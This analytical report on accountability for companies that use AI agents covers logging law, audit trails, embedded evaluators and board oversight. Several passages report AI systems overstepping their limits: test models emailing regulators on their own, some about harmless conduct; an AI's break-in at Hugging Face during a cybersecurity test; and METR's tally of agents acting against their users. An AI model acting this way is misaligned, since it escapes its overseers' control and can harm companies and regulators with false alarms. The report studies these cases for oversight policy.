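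In both the Australian and the Anthropic cases, the AI company had the evidence long before it looked. The attack on Hugging Face, which an outsider had noticed and announced, prompted it to look. Good records made the later searches possible and fast, but they did not prompt anyone to search, which a tip from an employee does.

The 29 days before OpenAI emailed Australia are a different problem, because the investigation had already succeeded and people at the company knew about the breach. More detailed transcripts would not have made them tell anyone sooner, though a legal deadline might have. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

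### Fewer reviewers at Meta

Meta has automated work in its risk review division, which exists partly because a regulator demanded it. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. The settlement also required it to review new and changed products for privacy risks and to let an independent assessor examine its privacy program. The Hans India's *Meta Replaces Privacy and Risk Teams with AI, Sparking Oversight Concerns* traces the division to that settlement.

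Meta used to require risk assessors to approve a new feature before it could reach users. In May 2025, the American public radio station WYSU (2025) carried a report that Meta would no longer require this by default. Product teams would judge many of the risks themselves and decide whether to request a manual review. In October, Meta laid off more than 100 people who worked on privacy and risk. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Michel Protti, Meta's compliance chief for products, explained in a memo that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process".

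People at Meta still review products with high or unfamiliar risks, while AI now reviews low-risk updates and people audit them afterwards, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). This is a sensible way to use scarce experts if the sorting is reliable. But a feature that the system wrongly classes as low-risk may reach users before any privacy specialist has seen it.

Automated review could well give the independent assessor a better record, since every product would get the same questions and a timestamp. But the assessor, and the commission behind it, have lost more than 100 people who knew which products had worried the reviewers and whether anyone had pressed them to approve. The Week also mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing products down. Former reviewers could tell the commission about such pressure, at least for a few years. With an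 automated reviewer, managers who want faster approvals can change its thresholds instead of pressing staff, and an assessor would discover the change only by asking for the old settings.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a related reason for cutting his own division that month. He wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". He is probably right, but colleagues also find out what is going on through those conversations.

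Meta's own history shows that internal records cannot simply replace employees as a way for outsiders to learn of problems. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research, some of it about the harm Instagram might do to teenagers, and gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal. Many employees could already read these documents on the company's internal network, but outsiders saw them because Haugen decided to share them.

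### When the agent reports its employer

Perhaps agents could also take over the role of telling outsiders that something is wrong. An agent that handles claims would see an instruction to refuse more of them, and it could report this with the evidence attached, without risking an income or a career.

AI models have reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders in tests. In May 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional drug company, found evidence that the company was falsifying clinical trial results, and emailed American regulators. The researchers had given it access to email and told it to act boldly in the service of its values. Anthropic warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could make such reports by mistake.

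In October 2025 Anthropic released an automated tool for testing AI models and used it to present models from several developers with invented corporate secrets. Whether the models tried to report the company depended partly on how much freedom they had and whether its leaders were involved. Some also tried to report conduct that the researchers had designed to be harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Newer models may judge better, but they would still see only the documents that the company using them provided.

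Even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work for the regulator. Suppose the invented insurer's agents wrongly suspect it of misconduct in one claim out of every 1,000 and email the regulator each time. The insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, so the regulator would receive 200 mistaken reports. If 100 insurers of the same size used similar agents, it would receive 20,000. If each report took a day to check, the regulator would need about 91 examiners working 220 days a year just to dismiss the mistaken ones, and they would probably miss some genuine warnings.

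Agents are also less varied than employees. Sixty claims handlers have different consciences, so one may report a problem even if the other 59 do not. Thousands of runs of one model under the same instructions are likely to react similarly. If that model tends not to report problems, adding more agents barely raises the chance that one will.

In the principles it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to more or less rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue.

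For now, an agent's report would usually go to the company. This could be useful if the right person read it, but the Anthropic break-ins suggest that nobody might. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's latest model stopped its attack once it recognized that it was on the real internet. Anthropic still didn't know about the problem until its review in July, so whatever the model wrote about its discovery had no effect before then.

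An agent could send its concerns to a compliance officer, the board's audit committee or the regulator. A compliance officer can check a report against other files and dismiss a silly one within minutes, but answers to the managers whom the report may accuse. A regulator is independent of those managers but lacks context, and would need a faster way to receive reports than an inbox that someone opens once a day. The audit committee is more independent than the compliance officer and has more context than the regulator, but its members usually work part-time and would need staff to read the reports.

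### Whom whistleblower law protects

Existing whistleblower laws were written for people. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, among other offenses. The Dodd-Frank Act offers rewards as well as protection, and defines a whistleblower as an "individual". In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who has told only a supervisor, as whistleblowers often do at first, has to rely on other laws. British law protects "workers" who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a crime, a breach of a legal duty or certain other wrongs.

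An AI agent fits none of these categories, and protection from dismissal would do little for it anyway. The people who work with it need protection more. If one of the insurer's four remaining employees forwards an agent's warning to the regulator, British law should protect her just as if she had noticed the problem herself, as long as she reasonably believes the warning. That condition may be harder to meet if she has only a model's opinion and can't see the claims it is based on.

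A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law covers only concerns about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law itself, so it might not protect an employee who reports that her company is too slow to tell a foreign government about a break-in.

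There is a larger gap on the company's side. In Britain, a contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure is void, and American securities rules forbid companies from impeding individuals from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither rule covers the instructions a company gives an AI agent. The insurer could order all its agents never to contact the regulator, and it might have a respectable reason, such as avoiding thousands of mistaken reports that contain customers' private details. If the insurer keeps old versions of its instructions, an investigator could read that order later, but only if something else led her to ask for it.

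## Proposals to make logging mandatory

An investigator can read an old instruction only if somebody kept it, and many companies that run AI agents keep such records voluntarily. A law could make this mandatory. The European Union has passed such a law for some systems, financial regulators are applying older record-keeping rules to AI, and American stock markets have years of experience with mandatory records of automated trading.

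### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, so notes that an employee types up afterwards don't count. The logs must help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor it in daily use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act doesn't prescribe a format or particular fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input behind each match, and the people who checked the result.

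Under Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, both the company that built the claims agent (the provider) and the insurer that uses it (the deployer) must keep the logs they control. They must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Banks and insurers store the logs with the records financial law already requires. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

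The logs stay with the companies until an authority asks for them. Article 21 requires a provider to give a national authority access to its logs if the authority gives reasons for its request, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. For an insurer, that authority would normally be its financial supervisor. A customer seriously affected by a high-risk system's decision can often ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act doesn't entitle her to see the logs, and it gives external auditors and boards no new access.

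### Most office work falls outside

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues write that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. For a company's internal work, that is more accurate than Help Net Security's article, which tells developers that their agent probably is high-risk. The classification depends on what the system is for. It covers safety components, certain regulated products, and particular uses in eight areas listed in an annex, including hiring and managing workers, scoring people's credit, deciding on public benefits, and assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. The annex doesn't include ordinary bookkeeping, purchasing, software development or writing the board's quarterly page.

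Home insurance claims aren't on the list either. If the invented insurer opened a branch in Dublin, the Act would require logs from an agent that ranked job applicants there, but not from the agents that refused the ceiling claim. Other laws might require some record of the refusal. The cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in wasn't a listed use, although the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

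A system used in a listed area can also be exempt if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Help Net Security considers this hard to argue for an agent that uses tools and acts on the results. A company might still try, by having the agent draft each decision and an employee click "approve". If employees approved nearly every draft within seconds, the agent would in effect be deciding. But an authority might need logs to prove this, and a company that believed its system was exempt would have kept none.

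### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk obligations were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026 for the uses in the annex, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that simplified and delayed parts of the EU's digital rules, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready, including two that cover logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that both were still drafts. Once the EU formally recognizes a European standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

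The engineers and companies who write these standards may therefore decide more than legislators did. If a standard requires logging the time of every human approval, a regulator will be able to check whether a manager approved a refusal before the letter went out. She won't be able to check this if the standard requires only the start and end times of each run. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents.

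Article 12 also doesn't say that logs must be tamper-evident. Logs without this protection can still have value as evidence, since courts routinely accept ordinary business records, though in the Horizon cases they trusted them too readily. Help Net Security's article, whose author is building a tool that signs agents' logs, therefore goes too far in claiming that logs have "zero" value as evidence if a company can't show that nobody silently altered them. A standard that required protection against later edits would still spare courts arguments about whether logs were altered, which they are badly placed to settle.

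### The ceiling claim under the Act

If legislators added home-insurance claims to the annex, an investigator looking into the ceiling claim would be better off, but the law would still leave gaps.

| What she wants to know | What the Act would provide | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent refused the claim? | An automatic log | An identifier for each agent |
| Did a manager approve the refusal first? | A system designed to allow human oversight | The time of the approval |
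| Would March's agent refuse it again? | Technical documentation, which the provider keeps for ten years | A working copy of the model and instructions |
| Did refusals rise last spring? | At least six months of logs | Everything older |
| Why did the agent refuse? | An explanation from the insurer | The transcript, and any assurance that the explanation is true |

Six months is short, given that the median fraud in the fraud examiners' survey went undetected for 12 months. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first half of the record by the time of detection, including the decision that started the fraud. If the regulator took another six months to ask for the logs, none from before the discovery would remain. A company that expects a lawsuit usually has to stop deleting relevant records, but it may not expect one until a customer complains. In England a claimant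 generally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

Keeping everything for six years would put customers' privacy at risk. The transcripts may contain photographs of their homes, details of their debts or accounts of illness, and anyone who broke into the archive could take them all. The Act allows data-protection law to shorten the period. The insurer could keep the times, decisions, identifiers and instructions for six years but delete most photographs much sooner. The auditor could still count refusals by month and building age, but she couldn't rerun the older claims.

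### Old rules for new records

Financial regulators already have broad record-keeping rules. The American rule behind the WhatsApp fines requires brokerage firms to keep business communications for at least three years. Since a 2022 amendment, firms can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that records each change, when it happened and who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original. These requirements are more specific than Article 12, but they cover only the types of record that the rules list.

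The Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had not written retention rules specifically for AI by July 2026, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers covered in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panelists said that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. FINRA's 2026 oversight report has a separate section on generative AI, which suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and consider how to track what agents do. These suggestions are not binding, but following them would partly solve the auditor's problem with missing versions.

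Firms still have to decide what counts as a record. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *AI compliance* from the point of view of a law firm and Smarsh, a company that sells archiving software. A chatbot's conversation with a customer clearly counts as a communication, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not. Diana and colleagues find it much harder to argue that a firm must capture what agents and chatbots do internally. The insurer's records could then leave out the fraud-checking agent's note about possible staining, which another agent misread.

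Diana says that legal departments at financial firms are probably accepting more risk than usual because they don't want to hinder the use of AI. Robert Cruz of Smarsh warns that if firms have no strategy for retaining the output of AI tools, more staff may turn to unapproved tools. Some firms have settled for leaving the output in the program that produced it and extending the time before it is deleted. This costs little and lets investigators search the output, but the output is less protected against changes than it would be in a formal archive.

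British rules are broader. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires insurers to keep adequate records of matters its rules cover, including whether they handle claims fairly. This general rule covers the ceiling claim, which the EU's much more detailed law leaves out. But "adequate" is vague. An insurer may have met the standard for years with two lines of notes, and the rule doesn't say whether it must keep an agent's full transcript.

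On October 19, 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of good practices and areas for improvement that doesn't create new requirements. It encourages firms to maintain inventories of their AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). For the invented insurer, a useful entry would name the fraud-checking agent, the manager responsible for it, the model and version it runs on, the systems it can access, and where its logs are kept. A regulator who had never heard of this agent could then ask for its transcripts, but she still wouldn't learn about an assistant that an employee had set up without telling anyone.

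National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA also found that some firms lacked a structured approach to testing and governing AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. One firm had to redesign its product when the developer retired the underlying model. An auditor who wanted to rerun that product's earlier decisions could also have found the model unavailable.

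Vendors hold many of the important records. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered it in full had deployed agents, though only 2 percent reported agents with broad autonomy. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81 percent relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems. The respondents don't represent the whole sector, but a firm that depends on a contract for assurance should check whether the contract also lets the firm and its regulator see the vendor's logs.

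The FCA's chief executive told Parliament in October that the regulator wasn't asking for new powers over AI. However, it plans to extend its existing rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. A duty to report could be more useful than another log in cases like OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

### Labels that cross company boundaries

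An investigator who obtains logs from two companies has to match them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers for this sort of problem, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier names the agent and the company behind it, and can include details such as the underlying model.

Suppose the insurer's agent asks a repair company's agent to fix the ceiling for at most £2,000. The message carries labels identifying the insurer, the claims agent's configuration that week, and the particular run. It states the spending limit and an expiry date, and the insurer signs it with a secret key. The repair agent checks the signature, and both companies log the labels. If the repair company later bills £4,000, a regulator can find both companies' records of the exchange and see whether anyone authorized the larger sum.

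A label on each run wouldn't be enough for oversight. If each claim involves 21 runs, as in the largest system imagined earlier, the insurer produces 4.2 million labels a year. An overseer can use them only if she can trace each one to an agent on the register and to a manager responsible for it. Even then, she would know whom to question but not whether the decision was right.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings in which labeling agents becomes increasingly hard. A single organization can label all its own agents whenever it likes. Organizations that share a platform have to agree on rules. On the open internet, where the insurer might deal with a customer's personal agent, no central authority can impose a label. They list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

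Work on such standards has begun. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a concept paper on applying existing identity technology to software agents. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for "agentic finance" that would cover agents' identity and authority. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the regulator has given no further detail.

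Criminals won't label their agents honestly, but businesses can refuse to deal with unlabeled ones. The FCA expects financial firms to work out how to recognize an agent and what it may do, and to consider whether to accept its payments, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. If most banks turned away agents without a valid identifier, leaving an agent unlabeled would be much less useful.

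Permanent labels threaten privacy because companies could share records and track one customer's agent across businesses. The agent could instead use a different label with each business, and only an authorized body could link them. People would then have to trust whoever held the list of linked labels. American investors have already argued about whether to accept a similar risk with a database of stock trades.

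### Half an hour of trading

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. The two responsible regulators published their main account of this "flash crash" 147 days later, on September 30.

They traced much of the trouble to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a mutual-fund company. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

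Computers had recorded most of this trading, but exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats, their clocks weren't synchronized, and many records didn't identify the customer. Regulators had to collect the records and piece them together, much as Wijk and colleagues later did with the agents' message board.

In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges now report each order for American stocks and listed options, and any change, cancellation or trade, by the next morning. They use a common format and synchronized clocks. The system links the stages of an order as it passes between firms and gives each customer one code, even if she uses several brokers. Regulators can search these records without first requesting them from dozens of companies.

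It took a long time to build. The commission approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges replaced the first contractor in 2019 after missed deadlines. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the part with customer information wasn't fully in place until 2024.

The trail has been useful. In 2022 the commission accused an employee of a large asset manager of tipping off a friend about the firm's coming trades, a scheme it said had earned at least $47 million. Its staff had used the trail to uncover the friend's trading. Staff also used it to study the frenzy over GameStop shares in January 2021, including how many accounts had traded them. But they didn't publish that report until October, a longer wait than after the flash crash. Having the data ready doesn't ensure a quick public explanation, although politics or staffing may have caused more of the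 delay than the data did.

The Consolidated Audit Trail also doesn't cover futures, a gap that matters for its original purpose. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, though economists disagree about how much he contributed. The regulators' 2010 report hadn't mentioned him. Because he traded futures, the trail still wouldn't contain his orders. The futures exchange had them, and had questioned his trading before the crash.

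### Who pays, and who can look

In 2016 the commission expected the central system to cost no more than about $55 million a year to run. The budget for 2025 was close to $250 million. In 2023 the commission approved a funding plan that let exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers. A federal appeals court threw out that approval in July 2025, partly because the commission was still relying on its 2016 economic analysis. The ruling left the database in place.

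Opponents also object to the database itself. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in 2024 argue that collecting every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing is an unconstitutional search. Brokers have worried that thieves could work out their trading strategies from the data, especially after the commission admitted in 2017 that hackers had entered its own filing system. The commission dropped plans to collect Social Security numbers, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for individual investors. Regulators can still track a customer's trades by a code and ask the broker who the customer is. Later that year the commission's new chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a broad review of the system.

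A logging law for AI agents could leave out the most expensive part, which is linking every insurer's records overnight. Regulators could leave the logs with each insurer, require a common format, and store only short codes that would reveal whether a log was later changed. At about 3,000 characters a page, the hypothetical insurer's four million pages of transcripts would take up roughly 12 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory card. Ten photographs per claim would add perhaps six terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Security, privacy checks and making the records searchable would cost more than storage, but far less than linking the records overnight.

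Inspecting logs at the insurer would also help protect trade secrets. The insurer's instructions describe how its agents spot fraud, so publishing them would help fraudsters. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, and a regulator that inspects logs on site doesn't need a copy of everything. On-site inspection is better suited to suspicions about one firm than to problems that spread across many, for which a central database has an advantage.

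Mandatory logs can go unread, as Anthropic's transcripts did for up to three months. A law could require an independent reviewer to read a random sample. At the pace assumed earlier, reading 400 of the insurer's claims a year would take the reviewer about 27 working days. That sample would be large enough to estimate how common ordinary errors are, but not to find rare ones.

Companies may also respond to a logging law by moving sensitive work outside its scope. If the law applies only to AI agents, a manager can phone a colleague instead, or the company can give the task to a contractor or an employee with a spreadsheet. Legislators could avoid this by requiring records for decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. An insurer would then have to record the evidence, instructions and approvals behind every refused claim, including those refused by a claims handler. This would cost little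 for an insurer whose agents already keep transcripts, but more for small insurers that still rely on claims handlers, because their staff would have to write the records themselves.

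## Proposals for AI-assisted supervision and inside access

Even if every insurer kept full records, somebody would have to read them, so some proposals would give overseers AI to do the reading. A logging law also may not cover the discussions and test results that explain how a company uses its agents. Other proposals would let outsiders work inside the company, where they could ask for information that no law lists.

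### What financial supervisors already use

Financial supervisors call their software SupTech, short for supervisory technology. The term covers anything from a portal that rejects incomplete returns to a model that reads board minutes. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a research group that tracks these tools, found that 171 agencies in 107 countries had SupTech in live use, according to Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025). The lab also surveyed 139 authorities in 100 countries and describes them as moving from pilots to full deployment. In the next year's survey, 85 percent of authorities in advanced economies reported using SupTech, according to Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026).

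The figures for AI are much lower. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a Cambridge survey that found only two in ten regulators reported advanced AI adoption, and that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. These surveys also count the tools agencies have, which doesn't show whether the tools help them find anything they would otherwise have missed.

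One of the few measured results comes from Project Hertha, which the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, ran with the Bank of England and reported on in 2025. A bank looking for money launderers sees mainly its own customers' accounts, while the operator of a payment system sees transfers between all the banks. The project simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. Adding the operator's analysis helped banks find 12 percent more illicit accounts than they found alone, and 26 percent more when the criminals behaved in unfamiliar ways. The gain came from seeing activity across firms, and an insurance regulator with records from ten insurers might similarly notice that all ten began refusing claims for slow leaks after the same vendor's update. But the researchers could score the results only because they had simulated the criminals and knew which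 accounts were illicit, which a real supervisor would not know.

Audit regulators have published more about auditors' use of AI than about their own. In 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. The firms tested tools before releasing them but did not formally measure whether the tools improved audits. In the United States, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported in 2024 that firms were using generative AI mostly for administration and research. The board now also requires auditors who analyze a company's electronic data to do more to evaluate whether the data is reliable, which matters because even a model that reads every transaction adds little if the company has supplied the wrong data.

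### A public file for each government system

Government agencies also have overseers of their own, and Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law to help them deal with AI.

The first is a *Model and System Dossier*, a file that an agency would add to the official record whenever it relies on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases. For a system that helps decide disability claims, the file would describe its role, the data behind it, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and the plan for monitoring it. It would also list every change to the system, name the officials responsible, and explain anything the vendor keeps secret. The agency would have to report whether officials use their power to overrule the system, and why it went ahead despite any flaw it couldn't fix. A claimant could challenge a decision in court by pointing to a gap in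 the file.

Caputo's *material-model-change trigger* covers updates to a model. Suppose an agency refuses 60 percent of the million benefit applications it receives each year, and its vendor supplies a new version of the model. The agency runs 10,000 old applications through both versions, and the new one refuses 62 percent. Nobody has amended a rule, but about 20,000 more people a year would be refused benefits. If the agency had set a threshold of one percentage point in advance, this increase would require it to update the Dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect.

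The overall rate could also stay at 60 percent while the new version refused more people with depression and fewer with back injuries. So Caputo would also look for changes in who is affected, which factors drive the decisions, and the model's basic design. He mostly asks for less than a full rulemaking, which can take years, but he thinks an update that in effect rewrites a rule should go through the normal process for amending one.

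Under *deference to audit*, judges would ask whether an agency had tested its system to a set standard and had an independent party confirm this, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. If the agency had done both, they would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but would probably need an expert to find it. Caputo suggests that courts could let such experts see a vendor's secrets under a nondisclosure order.

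He would divide the auditing between units inside each agency, existing watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central reviewer for the most consequential systems. These bodies would need more technical staff. He says he would be proved wrong if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems, because the Dossier would then be just more paperwork. Nobody can test that until an agency tries the Dossier.

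A private insurer has no official record of this kind, but its regulator could ask for a similar file. The trigger may be the most useful part to borrow, because the regulator would learn of a new version before the old one disappeared.

### Six outsiders at Anthropic

Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To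 Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

On October 15, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. This arrangement falls somewhat short of editorial independence but is far better than a confidential report. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

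Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

The METR staff may learn things that no formal request would have produced. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. To protect its secrets, Anthropic requires the METR staff to work separately from METR researchers who collaborate with it on other projects. Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets could attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

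METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that part of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. For its review of another report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed whether the redactions were justified, which gives readers some assurance about text they can't see. METR's heavily redacted October assessment gave readers much less to judge by.

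Six evaluators is also very few, since each would have 5,000 agents to watch if 30,000 were running at once on Anthropic's busiest platform. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice with them.

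Even large teams of examiners miss problems. In 2012 two American agencies had about 110 examiners at JPMorgan, but none in the offices of the investment unit that lost about $6 billion that year. The bank's routine reports had shown the unit repeatedly exceeding its risk limits, and a Senate investigation found that examiners had not followed up. Software could easily have flagged those breaches. Bank examiners, unlike METR, have an agency behind them that can order a bank to change. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outside evaluators at AI companies can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

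### Inquiries after an incident

Evaluators who work inside a company may be well placed to notice problems, but METR also wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review those investigations in depth. It proposes that companies systematically log incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions. METR had already documented 44 such incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

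These researchers could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behavior. In the most thorough inquiries, developers would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared. An investigator could then ask how training had produced the behavior, a question outside the scope of the August inquiry at OpenAI. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. In October it also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about limits on access.

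### Who picks the auditor

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) have the auditor report to the board committee and don't mention publishing the report.

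| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider may see | What the outsider may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | About as much as the company's risk teams | Findings without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI | "Employee-like" access | OpenAI reportedly sought significant control |
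| METR's incident proposal | Not fixed, but the researchers must be independent | Models, transcripts, staff and training data | A timely report that states the limits on access |
| White House Accord | Each company | Enough to assess its controls | No stated right |

In all the arrangements that companies have agreed to, the company chooses its own examiner. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their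 measurements. They became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about an AI company's safety.

Anthropic has made a similar proposal. Its June 2026 outline for legislation would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one, The Decoder reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a law.

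State legislators have also considered outside audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. This resembles Caputo's deference to audit, but here the company gaining protection might choose among competing certifiers, which would give certifiers a reason to be lenient to keep clients. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct, which would help most if the agency had staff to act on the reports.

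### What a board must ask for

The board committee in the Accord resembles the internal reporting system that Delaware law already expects. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up such a system for the company's main risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what the duty involves. Three people died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had seen worrying test results for years, but that the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. The directors replied that managers reported to them on operations in general. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

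For an insurer, fair handling of claims is probably just as central. If the insurer were a Delaware company, the duty would not require a human, rather than an AI agent, to write the board's quarterly page. A Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An agent's report might count as a company record, or as the report of the officer who sent it. Courts don't seem to have settled whether it does.

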